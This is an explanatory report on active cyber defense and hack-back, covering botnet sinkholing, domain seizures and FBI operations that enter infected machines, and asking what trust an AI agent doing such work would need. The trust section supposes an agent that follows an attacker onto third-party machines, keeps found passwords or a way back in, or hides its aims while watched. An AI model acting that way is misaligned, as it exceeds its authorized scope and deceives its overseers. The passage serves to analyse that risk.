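# Active cyber defense and hack-back: how much trust the work demands of an AI

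## What is active cyber defense, and where does hack-back begin?

Active cyber defense means taking action outside one's own network against a computer attacker. Milder forms include redirecting the traffic of infected machines and asking a court for control of the domain names an attacker uses. The strongest form is hack-back, in which the defender enters or damages the attacker's systems without the owner's permission. Some governments do this openly. For an American company, it is generally a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers. However, a presidential memorandum of August 2026 lets vetted companies run government-approved operations against foreign criminal groups. AI models can now do parts of this work, which raises the question of how much someone would need to trust a model before giving it the job.

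Suppose a thief steals a company's customer files, and two weeks later the company finds them on a server that somebody has rented from a hosting firm abroad. Without touching the server, the company can note its address, look for the files on criminal marketplaces, and pass what it learns to the police. It can also ask the hosting firm to close the account, or go to court. If its security staff hid tracking code in the files beforehand, that code may already be reporting which machines the files have passed through. To do more, the company has to break into the server. It could then read the logs to learn who else connects, delete its own files, encrypt them so that the thief can't use them, or wipe the whole machine.

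Something close to this happened in Australia, though a government agency acted instead of a company. In February 2025, Australia sanctioned ZServers, an internet infrastructure provider, and five of its Russian employees for their part in hosting and spreading data stolen from the health insurer Medibank Private in 2022. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, announced the sanctions in *Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack* (2025). ASD had already acted against the machines. In the foreword to its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024-25* (2025), deputy prime minister Richard Marles wrote that an offensive operation made the sanctions possible by disrupting criminal infrastructure that held the personal data of millions of people.

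### The basic terms

Attackers often work through other people's machines. A botnet is a set of infected machines that one operator controls remotely through a command server, usually without the owners' knowledge. Defenders can sometimes make the infected machines connect instead to a server the defenders control, called a sinkhole. A takedown is the coordinated removal of the domains, servers or accounts that an attacker depends on.

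A third-party machine belongs to neither the attacker nor the defender. Examples include an infected home computer and a university server that an attacker passes through on the way to a bank. An intruder can get into such a machine with a stolen password or an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access the owner never granted. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, the exploit is called a zero-day exploit.

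Before acting, a defender has to make two judgments that are easy to confuse. Target identification means deciding which machine is taking part in an attack, and attribution means deciding which person, group or state is behind it. The company in the example has an address, so it has made some progress on target identification, but it may not know who rents the server.

### The range of measures

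*Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a task force report from George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, arranges active defense measures along a range. It uses "active defense" more broadly than the definition above, so the range starts inside the defender's own network. It excludes passive defense (firewalls, antivirus software, patching) at one end and offense, where the task force put hacking back, at the other. The range covers eleven kinds of measure, listed here from the lowest impact and risk to the highest.

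| Measure | What the defender does | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Tells other defenders about threats and remedies | Other defenders' networks, with their consent |
| Tarpits, sandboxes, honeypots | Slows intruders down, tests suspect code in isolation, lures attackers to decoy servers | Own network |
| Denial and deception | Mixes false information with the real | Own network |
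| Hunting | Finds and evicts intruders who are already inside | Own network |
| Beacons that notify | Hides code in a file that raises an alarm when someone tries to take it | Own network |
| Beacons that inform | Hides code that reports on the machines a stolen file reaches | Attacker's or third parties' machines |
| Intelligence gathering | Observes criminal forums and markets, often under a false identity | Other people's sites |
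| Botnet takedowns | Cuts infected machines off from their command servers | Attacker's infrastructure and third-party machines |
| Sanctions, indictments, trade remedies | Helps a government to impose costs on known attackers | Courts, banks and trade |
| White-hat ransomware | Encrypts stolen files on a machine they are passing through | Third-party machines |
| Rescue missions | Breaks in to recover stolen data | Attacker's systems |

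The task force ordered the techniques by judgment, without numbers, and put impact and risk on a single scale, though the two do not always rise together. It describes hunting as having a good deal of impact for little risk. It says rescue missions, at the far end, rarely succeed because a capable thief will have copied the data elsewhere or backed it up offline. At that end, the scale is therefore mostly a ranking by risk. From takedowns onward, the task force wanted companies to act only in close cooperation with government.

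The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security offers further criteria for deciding on a particular operation. They include whether the measure stops an attack in progress or comes afterwards, and whether the defender means to gather intelligence, end the attack, recover property or punish the attacker. Reading data is easier to accept than destroying it, and affecting one's own network is easier to accept than affecting someone else's. It also matters who has authorized the measure and whether the defender has the skill to carry it out without collateral damage. A framework from the European think tank interface uses many of the same criteria and adds escalation, cost and the degree of automation.

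### Where the line to hack-back runs

Rescue missions are hard to classify under this scheme. The task force distinguishes them from hacking back by intent: a rescuer wants to retrieve what the thief took, while someone who hacks back wants to do damage. Yet the same document lists hacking back "to retrieve or delete stolen data" among offensive acts and says the law should continue to prohibit it. A company that breaks into the rented server to delete its own files could therefore find support for either label.

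In a separate statement printed with the report, Nuala O'Connor, one of the task force's four co-chairs, instead drew the line at gaining unauthorized access to another's computer, whatever the purpose. O'Connor, then head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that intent is hard to measure, particularly for the computer's owner, who may well be an innocent victim.

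O'Connor's disagreement with the main text is clearest in the Google case. After intruders breached its network in late 2009, Google traced them to a command server in Taiwan and found that they had targeted at least thirty other companies. According to press reports, Google entered that server without authorization. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security presents the episode as a case study in active defense, but O'Connor considered Google's conduct serious, with implications for national security and foreign law.

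O'Connor's test is easier to use than the other because an outsider can check whether a defender had permission to enter a system, but can't easily check what the defender intended. Under this test, a rescue mission to recover stolen data counts as hack-back, as does looking around the thief's server without changing anything.

Not everyone uses "hack-back" this way. A fellow writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy defines it loosely as retaliatory cyber action by a private party, which leaves governments out. In *Cyber Offense*, the lawyers Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) start with a victim penetrating the attacker's systems, but note that the term is now also used for infiltrating criminal forums and even for measures inside the victim's own network. This looseness has practical effects. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary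 networks, and an official later had to explain that this meant neither hack-back nor letters of marque, the old licenses for privateers.

### Three places of action

A defender can act on its own network, on the machines of uninvolved third parties, or on the attacker's systems. On its own network, it can observe, block and deceive attackers largely as it likes. As a rule of thumb, Raghavan and colleagues tell companies that measures inside the network are generally permissible and that legal risk begins at its edge. That edge is harder to find now that many companies keep their data on a cloud provider's machines.

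The owner of a third-party machine used in an attack is usually another victim. In *Active Cyber Defense*, Denning and Strawser call a measure cooperative if the network's owner knows of it and consents, and non-cooperative otherwise. Their example is Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers that stole banking details. In April 2011 American authorities, acting under a court order, had its command servers replaced with ones that sent the malware a command to stop. The owners of the infected machines had agreed to neither the infection nor this command, but Denning and Strawser argue that any of them would have preferred the malware stopped. That seems right for a command that only stops the malware, but it would be much harder to presume consent to a search of the machine.

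In their second case, the defender broke into the attacker's own computer. In 2011 the Georgian government found that someone had infected 300 to 400 computers in its agencies with a program that searched for documents containing words such as "NATO" and "CIA". When the government blocked the program, the spy started sending it by email. The Georgians then deliberately let him infect one machine and left an archive on it named "Georgian-NATO Agreement", with spyware inside. After he stole the archive and opened it, the spyware turned on his webcam, sent back pictures of him and searched his files, where it found instructions in Russian from his handler. Georgia had placed the bait on its own network, and the spy copied it to his computer himself. Denning and Strawser still count this as a non-cooperative counterstrike, though they note that he was at least complicit in his own infection.

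The rented server from the opening example does not fit neatly into any of these places. The thief controls it, but a hosting firm owns it, and other customers may have data on the same hardware. The company may not be able to tell from outside how much of the system is the attacker's and how much is a third party's.

### What the word "defensive" describes

"Defensive" describes an operation's purpose more than its effect on the machine. A command that deletes a file on someone else's server has the same effect whether a thief or a victim types it, and the server's owner sees an intruder either way.

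In an early private example from 1999, Conxion, which hosted the World Trade Organization's servers, came under a denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to make a site unreachable). Conxion traced the flood and sent it back to its source. It did this to protect a customer, but its response was technically a denial-of-service attack too.

The term "active defense" comes from military usage, where it openly included offensive action. General William DePuy of the US Army used it in the 1970s, after studying the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, for a mobile defense that wears an attacker down. The Pentagon's dictionary later defined it as "limited offensive action and counterattacks" to keep an enemy out of contested ground, as the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security recounts. *Offensive cyber*, from Australia's signals agency, ASD, lists preventing and disrupting cybercrime among the purposes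 of the agency's offensive operations, all of which need the government's explicit authorization. American writers classify much of the same activity as defense.

Most of what Denning and Strawser count as active cyber defense, such as a login system that locks an account after three wrong passwords, is plainly neither offensive nor necessarily dangerous. They would say the same of the whole category, properly understood, but they also include hack-back, which they describe as turning hacking or exploit tools directly against the source of an attack. A defensive purpose may justify hack-back, but it doesn't change the access the defender needs or the harm a mistake can do.

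### What it would mean to trust an AI with this

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Raghavan and colleagues describe how an agent could expose its owner to legal liability. An attacker has taken over a server inside a company's network. The company's agent, which scans the network continuously, queries that server as it would any other system and applies defensive measures that the company approved in advance. These actions carry little legal risk. If the agent then follows the attacker outside the network and acts against third-party machines, the company may be liable for unauthorized access, and it cannot use the software's autonomy as a defense.

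The agent in this scenario has done something its owner had no right to authorize, though it may be competent and have no selfish aims. There are several kinds of trust here, and an agent can deserve one without deserving the others.

One requirement is competence. An agent sent to the rented server has to find the right machine, recognize the company's files and remove them without destroying another customer's data. The second is that it keeps to its authorized scope, meaning the systems and actions permitted by whoever ordered the operation. If it comes across a password for a second server, it leaves that server alone or asks first. The third is that it has no aims of its own that the access would serve, so it does not keep the password for later or leave itself a way back in.

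Competence is a matter of capability, while the other two belong to alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its principals (the people it works for) intend and respects the limits they set, even when nobody is checking. An agent may be obedient but clumsy, and a skilled one may overstep because entering the next server looks like the quickest way to finish the job. Hidden aims are the hardest of these to test for, since an agent that had them would have reason to behave well while someone was watching.

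This report tests the claim that working inside an adversary's network requires more skill, more restraint, and more powerful tools and access than the other defensive jobs an AI might do, such as reading logs, repairing flaws in its owner's software or hunting intruders on its owner's network. On this view, the agent would need nearly an attacker's skill, would have to observe limits on machines whose owners never let it in, and would hold tools and access useful for almost any goal of its own.

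## How do defenders cut off a botnet without entering anyone's machine?

A botnet's operator can do little with an infected computer until it makes contact. Home routers and office firewalls usually block unsolicited connections from outside, so the malware starts the connection itself and checks the command server for instructions every few minutes or hours. Defenders often can't reach the infected machines either, but they can redirect those connections.

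### From a domain name to a sinkhole

Malware can carry the command server's numerical address, but then the operator loses the botnet as soon as a hosting firm closes that server. Most operators therefore build in a domain name, which the infected machine looks up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The machine sends its query to a resolver, usually one run by the internet provider. The resolver queries the registry, the organization in charge of an ending such as .com or .pl, to find out which name server is responsible for the domain. That name server supplies the address, and the infected machine connects to it. An operator who loses a server can rent another and update the domain's entry, and the infected machines will then connect to the new server.

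A defender can redirect malware that finds its server by looking up a domain name. Whoever controls the registry's entry for the domain can point it to a different name server, which answers with the address of a sinkhole, a server the defender runs. The malware looks up the name as before and connects to the sinkhole, without the defender logging in to the infected machine or altering a file on it.

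If the malware uses a fixed address, a network operator on the route can redirect the traffic to another machine or drop it. Either cuts off the botnet, but dropping the traffic leaves the defender with no record of which machines were trying to connect.

Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, carried out a small operation of this kind against a botnet built with Citadel, a kit that criminals bought to make their own banking malware. All of the botnet's command servers used three domain names ending in .pl. On February 27, 2013, the Polish registry locked the names so that their holder could no longer change the records, and the traffic then went to a sinkhole. CERT Polska counted 11,730 machines that connected (*Citadel plitfi botnet report*, 2013).

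### What a sinkhole operator sees and could do

A sinkhole records the time of each call, the address it came from and whatever the malware sent, which for some malware includes stolen passwords. The number of addresses can differ from the number of infected machines, because many office computers may share one address and a home connection's address may change overnight. After a much larger action against Citadel in June 2013, Microsoft estimated that at least 1.2 million computers, and possibly 2 million, were calling its sinkhole, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Liberates More Than 1.2 Million PCs From Citadel Botnet*.

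If the malware doesn't check who sends its commands, the operator of a sinkhole can also tell it to stop, delete itself or download another program. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) found that the Conficker worm accepted only files carrying its makers' digital signature, so other people could count the infected machines but not command them. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, therefore overstated the danger when it described an early version of the worm as a botnet in waiting for whoever registered the right domain names. Coreflood had no protection that blocked the stop command American authorities sent in 2011.

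Most sinkhole operators only count the infected machines and notify the people responsible for them. Without a court order, anyone who sends a command to a stranger's computer may be breaking the same law as the botnet's operator. The sender also can't see what the machine is used for. A command to uninstall the malware may work on every test machine and still crash a computer in a hospital.

Notifying the owners of infected machines is slower. In 2026, American and European authorities and the security firm CrowdStrike cut off Sality, a botnet dating from 2003. Its infected machines now contact CrowdStrike's computers, and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation uses the resulting records to help internet providers and national agencies find the owners, according to TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*. The provider still has to warn its customer, who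 has to act on the warning. Until then the malware stays on the machine, and if the defender loses the domain name, the machine will contact the domain's next holder.

### When the domain name changes every day

Seizing one domain works only while the malware depends on it. Some malware instead contains a domain-generating algorithm, which computes a new list of names from the date. The operator runs the same algorithm, registers one of the upcoming names and waits for the infected machines to try it. Defenders can compute the list too, once they have reverse-engineered the malware (worked out how it operates from the finished program).

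Conficker began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008 and infected an estimated 9 to 15 million at its peak, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. Its first two versions each generated 250 domain names a day under a handful of top-level domains. Microsoft, antivirus firms, registries and academic researchers formed a group to register or block those names before the worm's author could use them. The author responded in March 2009 with a third version, which most researchers call Conficker C and Microsoft calls Conficker.D. It was programmed to generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, under 110 top-level domains, mostly country codes such as .pl and .ca.

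Each infected machine tried only 500 of those names, once a day. If the author registered one name, a given machine had about a 1% chance (500 in 50,000) of trying it that day. The reconstructed code in Porras and colleagues' analysis picks names at random and can pick the same one twice, which lowers the chance to 0.995%. One name would reach about 10,000 of a million infected machines in a day. Registering *k* names would reach a share of 1 − (1 − *k*/50,000)^500, assuming that every machine was online long enough to finish its list.

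| Names the author registers that day | Share of infected machines reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The last row shows that even if defenders blocked 49,500 of the day's names, or 99% of them, an author who registered the remaining 500 would still reach nearly every machine. If defenders left just one name open each day, an author who registered it would have a 1% chance of reaching each machine that day, and would reach about a quarter of the machines within a month. Symantec made the same point with a simulation, but noted that its model was very simple and assumed ideal conditions.

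The new version also made sinkholing harder. It ignored any domain name that led to more than one address or to an address on a built-in blacklist, and it would not contact the same address twice in a day's round. A defender who pointed thousands of names at one sinkhole would therefore be contacted by each machine at most once per round. A defender who held only one name would see about 1% of the botnet each day, enough to estimate its size but not to warn all the victims.

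Blocking on this scale depended mostly on persuading people. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), staff at ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, contacted the registry for each affected domain ending. Accounts of the result differ. The slides of DNS-OARC's *Does the DGA work* call Conficker C "not possible to contain". iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the defenders' coalition considered keeping Conficker's author from taking control its biggest success, and failing to clean the infected computers its biggest failure. Both views can be right, because the author may have been blocked or may not have tried very hard to take control. Earlier blocking was certainly incomplete. According to the Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010), nearly a million machines moved from the older versions to Conficker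 C despite the group's efforts.

In 2020 Microsoft used the same method against Necurs, a botnet that had infected over nine million computers. Microsoft worked out the algorithm Necurs used to generate domain names and blocked more than six million of them in advance. Conficker C would have generated that many in four months.

### When there is no central server

Conficker C had a second channel that did not use domain names, through which infected machines could find one another and pass along signed files. GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords and delivered ransomware, used this peer-to-peer design as its main means of control. Each infected machine stored the addresses of some others and exchanged updates, settings and stolen data with them, so removing one machine left the rest connected.

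Estimates from the time put the Gameover Zeus botnet at 500,000 to one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, according to Hunton's *DOJ Announces Multinational Efforts to Disrupt Gameover Zeus Botnet*. On May 30, 2014, the FBI, the British and European police agencies and several private partners took control of the botnet in Operation Tovar. Shadowserver (2014) supplied infrastructure and collected data on the infected machines so that their owners could be told. The authorities also seized domains, but that was not enough for the peer-to-peer part of the botnet. The participants used technical measures to redirect the infected machines to a sinkhole, according to Sophos' *Operation Tovar*.

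Defenders generally cut off a peer-to-peer botnet by joining it and getting the infected machines to replace their lists of peers with addresses that the defenders control. They have to reach most of the machines at nearly the same time, because the network can repair itself if many machines still hold a real peer's address. The method requires a working knowledge of the malware's private protocol. It also comes closer to entering the machines than a domain seizure does, because the defenders send messages that change what the malware has stored, although they run no program on the machines.

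### How a company gets a domain name through the courts

A company needs a court order to make a registry hand over a criminal's domain name. In the United States, companies such as Microsoft and Google file a civil suit against the unknown operators as "John Does". They file under seal and ask for a temporary restraining order without the other side present, because an operator who heard about the case could move the botnet within hours. Once the registries have acted, the company publishes the court papers and notifies the defendants as best it can. The defendants seldom appear, and the court then usually replaces the temporary order with a longer one.

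Google's case against BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices running Android's open-source software, shows what such an order contains. In its *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that Google was likely to prove violations of the CFAA and of the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written against organized crime. The court gave registries three business days to begin moving the listed domains into an account under Google's control. It also allowed Google to ask hosting firms to cut off the operators and to keep quiet until they had done so. Other people's content on those domains was to move to new addresses, and its owners were to be notified. Google posted a $75,000 bond and may ask the court to add domains.

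Microsoft used the same route in June 2026 against Amadey and StealC. Criminals used Amadey to install other malware on a computer and StealC to steal its passwords. The docket in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) shows that the company filed its sealed suit on June 10, got a restraining order the next day and published the case on June 24. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) links the two tools to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May alone. It also reports that the company disrupted over 200 command servers and, by the time of the announcement, had identified more than 18,000 victim computers and cut them off from criminal control. The 140,000 and 18,000 figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into a success rate.

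Investigators also used AI models, including Microsoft's Copilot, to analyze the malware. Microsoft says this turned hours or days of work into minutes and helped reveal that two separately developed tools shared infrastructure, which let its lawyers treat them as one conspiracy. Microsoft is describing its own product, but reading code and finding connections are plausible tasks for a model.

Even after defenders cut off StealC, the data it had already stolen remained exposed. Dutch police provided records taken from about 353,000 computers over the preceding year, and Shadowserver shared them through national response teams and network owners so that victims could change their passwords (Shadowserver, *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*, 2026).

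Domains used in a botnet may also belong to an established company. In July 2026 the FBI, with help from Google and others, seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, a service that rents out home internet connections and belongs to a publicly traded Israeli firm. Krebs (2026) reports in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* that security companies had linked NetNut to a botnet of at least two million devices.

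### Two seizures that went wrong

In June 2013, Microsoft acted against more than a thousand botnets built with the Citadel kit. US Marshals accompanied Microsoft's technicians to two data centers, and response teams and registrars in 87 countries helped redirect domain names, according to *Microsoft, FBI Shutter Citadel Botnets Seeking to End $500M Crime Spree* (Lemos, 2013).

Some of those domains were no longer in criminal hands. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust* reports a Swiss researcher's complaint that more than 300 of the over 4,000 seized domains already led to his own sinkholes, which supplied Shadowserver with the addresses of infected machines. Seizing these domains took nothing from the criminals and interrupted a working source of warnings to victims. He estimated that 25% of the seized domains, or about a thousand, belonged to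 researchers' sinkholes, according to TimW (2013), in *Microsofts botnet take down criticised*.

The mistake is easy to make, because a sinkholed name still appears in the malware and infected machines still connect to it. Microsoft had made the same mistake in a 2012 action against the related Zeus malware. But by 2013, as The Register (2013) pointed out, law enforcement and security organizations could consult a private registry of sinkholes. In *Initial revelations and results of the Citadel botnet operation* (2013), Microsoft responded that it was working closely with key researchers and using what it learned to help free people's computers from Citadel. This describes a benefit of the operation but doesn't explain why the company took the researchers' domains.

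The second case did much more harm to outsiders. No-IP is a dynamic DNS service, which gives customers a fixed name for a home or office connection whose address keeps changing. Millions of these names are subdomains of a few domains that No-IP owns. Microsoft was pursuing two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, and eWeek reported that, by Microsoft's count, No-IP hosted 93% of the domains they used. On June 30, 2014, Microsoft took over 23 of No-IP's domains under a court order without warning the company.

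Microsoft planned to filter the traffic by having its name servers send the malicious names to a sinkhole and answer for all the others as usual. It promised the court that legitimate activity would continue "with no disruption", according to a brief quoted by a reader commenting on DShield's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (2014). But nearly five million names stopped working, and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). Security Affairs reported that a No-IP spokeswoman said Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic. Microsoft returned the domains after two days, but the last users were not back online for nearly a week, according to Lemos's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (2014).

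The civil liberties group EFF called the order "99.6% overbroad", a figure that comes from comparing the 18,000 targets with the five million names. The percentage is right, but it describes the outage that happened. If the filter had worked, most users might not have noticed the seizure. Microsoft apologized for the outage and settled with No-IP, which maintained that it would have removed the abusive customers if Microsoft had asked. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, supported this claim, telling Krebs (2014) that No-IP had always been very responsive to researchers and the police.

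### What skill and trust the work needs

To cut off a botnet this way, defenders need to be able to reverse-engineer malware and run name servers under heavy load. They also need to compile an accurate list of domains and get registries in many countries to act on it together. They don't need an exploit against anyone's system. Peer-to-peer botnets are the most demanding, because the defender has to use the malware's protocol well enough for infected machines to accept the messages.

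An AI model that reads malware and proposes a list of domains needs fairly little trust. It has no access to other people's machines, and a wrong entry does harm only if the company's lawyers, a judge and a domain registry all let it through. All three let wrong entries through in the Citadel and No-IP cases, where the judge had heard only from Microsoft and had to rely on the information it supplied. Checking the sinkhole registry or calling No-IP's abuse department would have brought in somebody who knew more.

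Running the sinkhole takes more trust. Its logs list compromised computers and may contain the owners' passwords. If the malware accepts unsigned commands, whoever runs the server could also take over the botnet. A defender can reduce that risk by letting an AI agent read the logs but not reply to the machines, since read access is enough for counting infections and sending notifications.

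## What do governments do when they enter infected machines?

A government with a court order can send commands to infected machines, which most sinkhole operators avoid doing. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorized law enforcement work, and since 2016 a single American judge has been able to approve an operation on infected computers across the country. The FBI has used this power to delete malware from companies' mail servers, home routers and thousands of Windows computers. The owners were victims of the hackers, and few of them knew in advance that the FBI would access their machines.

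### The warrant

A federal search warrant normally covers only property in the judge's district, but a botnet may have machines in all 94 federal districts. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* quotes a warning that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants "would be impossible as a practical matter". The judicial committee that drafts the rules of criminal procedure responded with an amendment to Rule 41, which governs search warrants. The amendment took effect on December 1, 2016.

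Under the amendment, a magistrate judge can authorize a remote search outside the district in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology, such as an anonymity network, to hide a computer's location. The second, which fits botnets, is when the FBI is investigating damage to computers under the CFAA and the damaged computers are in five or more districts. The judge must sit in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred, which for a large botnet could be almost anywhere in the country.

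The rule covers searching, seizing and copying, but not explicitly deleting. Prosecutors deal with this by treating the malware as a tool used in the crime, so that removing it from a machine counts as a seizure. In its warrant application against Qakbot, a botnet that gave ransomware gangs a way into companies, the Justice Department (2023) asked to seize or copy data related to the malware as "evidence and instrumentalities" of the offenses.

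The judge sees a sworn affidavit from an FBI agent, with one attachment describing the machines and another describing the data the agents want. The papers describe the machines as a class, without naming their owners. For example, the heading of the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* refers to "specified routers in the United States infected with KV Botnet malware". The agent files the papers under seal, and the judge hears from only one side, as in Microsoft's civil suits. In another Justice Department affidavit, the agent says it includes enough facts to show probable cause, but not everything the agent knows. This wording is standard, but it means the judge must rely on the FBI to point out any weakness in its own plan.

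Owners hear about the search afterwards, if at all. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* require the officer to make "reasonable efforts" to serve a copy of the warrant and a receipt on the person whose property was searched or whose information was taken. The officer may do this electronically, by any means reasonably calculated to reach that person, but does not have to succeed. The FBI often has only an internet address for a home router, so it has to ask the internet provider to pass on the notice, and the customer could easily mistake it for a scam.

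### Coreflood: stopping the malware without removing it

The Coreflood operation of April 2011 came before the amendment. The government instead sued the unknown operators in federal court in Connecticut and obtained a temporary restraining order, much as Microsoft does in its botnet cases. The Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit that maintains widely used internet software, ran the substitute server that sent infected computers the malware's own exit command.

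The malware then stopped running but stayed on the disk. It started again whenever the owner switched the computer on, then called the server and received the same exit command. This worked only as long as the government kept the server and the court order in place. The government said it would not read any files on the infected machines, and it didn't need to read them to send the command.

Within about ten days, the number of daily calls from American computers fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000, according to the government's filings. The command itself lowered the count, because a stopped copy of Coreflood makes no further calls until the computer restarts, so the drop doesn't show that seven out of eight computers were clean. The pause still gave antivirus makers time to catch up, because Coreflood's operators could no longer update their malware to evade antivirus programs.

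Before removing Coreflood, the FBI asked owners for written consent and warned them that uninstalling the malware might have unforeseen effects on their computers. It then removed Coreflood from roughly 19,000 of the botnet's two million computers, or around 1%. Those computers belonged to about two dozen organizations. Most owners of infected computers were people at home, whom the FBI would have had to find and persuade one at a time.

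### Exchange: removal without asking

Ten years later the FBI acted without waiting for consent. In early 2021 several hacking groups used zero-day exploits against Microsoft Exchange Server, software that many organizations use to run their own email. They left behind web shells, small scripts that let an intruder send commands to the server from a web browser. Microsoft's update closed the original flaw but did not necessarily remove a web shell that was already there.

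The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a joint warning on March 10. Owners removed thousands of web shells, but the FBI said hundreds remained on American servers at the end of the month. In April the FBI entered those servers through the web shells, using the passwords the hackers had set. It copied each web shell as evidence and then sent a command to delete it. According to Hunton (2021), the FBI designed the command to delete only the web shell.

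The same narrow design left a lot undone. The FBI didn't look for other malware or install Microsoft's update, so unpatched servers remained open to the next intruder. The Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch their servers and expel hackers from their networks. Removing the web shells also removed a visible trace of the break-in, so an administrator who looked for one afterward might conclude that nothing had happened.

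That makes notifying the owners a necessary part of the cleanup as well as a courtesy. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI did not inform the owners or get their consent beforehand. It tried to reach them afterwards, by email or through their internet providers.

### The KV botnet: a fix that a restart undoes

In December 2023 the FBI entered hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had infected them with KV Botnet malware and was routing its traffic through them so that its intrusions into American infrastructure appeared to come from ordinary American connections. Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models whose manufacturers no longer issued security updates.

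The operation deleted the malware and blocked the routers from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the government first tested the operation extensively on the relevant Cisco and NetGear models, and the commands neither affected the routers' normal functions nor collected the content of anyone's communications. These claims come from the agency that ran the operation, but home routers are well suited to this kind of test because the FBI can buy the same model, install the same software and try the commands many times before using them on other people's routers.

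The FBI designed the block to be temporary. An owner who objected to it, or whose connection stopped working, could remove it by restarting the router. But routers also restart after a power cut, and an owner who had never heard of the operation would then lose the protection without knowing it. The FBI could have made a more permanent change, but owners would have found a mistake harder to reverse.

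Even while the block held, the routers still had their flaws, and no update was coming to fix them. The Justice Department said that Volt Typhoon or anyone else could still exploit the flaws, and it urged owners to replace the routers. This was probably the most useful advice in the announcement, but owners had to act on it themselves and pay for the replacement.

### PlugX: telling the malware to delete itself

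PlugX is malware that gives its operator remote control of a Windows computer. A Chinese group called Mustang Panda had used its own version to spy on governments, businesses and dissident groups since at least 2014. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia found the server the group used to control infected computers, and by July 2024 French police had taken over the infrastructure, according to Courthouse News. Sekoia had also noticed that this version of PlugX accepted a self-delete command, which made it remove the files it had created, stop running and erase its own program.

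The FBI tested the command with its French partners and concluded that it worked without affecting a computer's legitimate functions or collecting the content of its files. The Justice Department obtained the first of nine successive warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. The operation probably took months because a computer can receive the command only when it is on and the malware contacts its control server. The American part of the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, and the FBI asked internet providers to tell the owners.

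Authorities in ten countries outside the United States used Sekoia's technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that the campaign sent 59,475 disinfection payloads to 5,539 internet addresses. That is nearly eleven payloads per address, so 59,475 can't be the number of addresses cleaned. Several computers may share an address, and one computer may have received the payload more than once.

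This version of PlugX also spreads through USB drives. Deleting it from a computer leaves copies on unplugged drives intact, and they can infect the computer again when someone plugs them in. The command also did not remove other malware or recover documents that Mustang Panda had already stolen.

### Two operations in 2026

In the Exchange, KV and PlugX cases, the FBI removed what the hackers had installed. Operation Masquerade, announced in April 2026, changed the settings on other people's routers. A unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had broken into TP-Link routers and pointed them to DNS resolvers it controlled. It could then send selected people to imitations of sites such as Outlook and steal their passwords. The Justice Department said the affected routers were in more than 23 states.

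iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts the number of routers that the FBI changed in the thousands. The FBI got in by the same remote access method that the GRU had used. It collected evidence of the unit's activity and replaced the Russian resolvers with those of the owners' internet providers.

The government again tested the commands on the affected hardware and its software beforehand, and owners could undo the changes with a factory reset. An error here could have done more immediate harm than failing to delete a file. If the FBI had entered an address that didn't work, websites would have stopped loading for everyone in the house, and they probably wouldn't have known why.

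The most recent operation, in November 2026, targeted the Gootloader malware. Its operator broke into WordPress websites and added pages offering sample legal documents, which search engines listed alongside legitimate results. A lawyer who downloaded one could infect the office computer, and ransomware gangs could then buy access to it. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) attributes about $28.8 million in losses to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. With court authorization, the FBI and its partners removed the malware from more than 100 servers, some of which hosted compromised WordPress sites.

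The authorities cleaned 681 infected websites worldwide, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Four days after the announcement, the FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) reported that the bureau had identified more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites by October. The two counts may not cover the same sites, but together they suggest that a substantial share remained infected.

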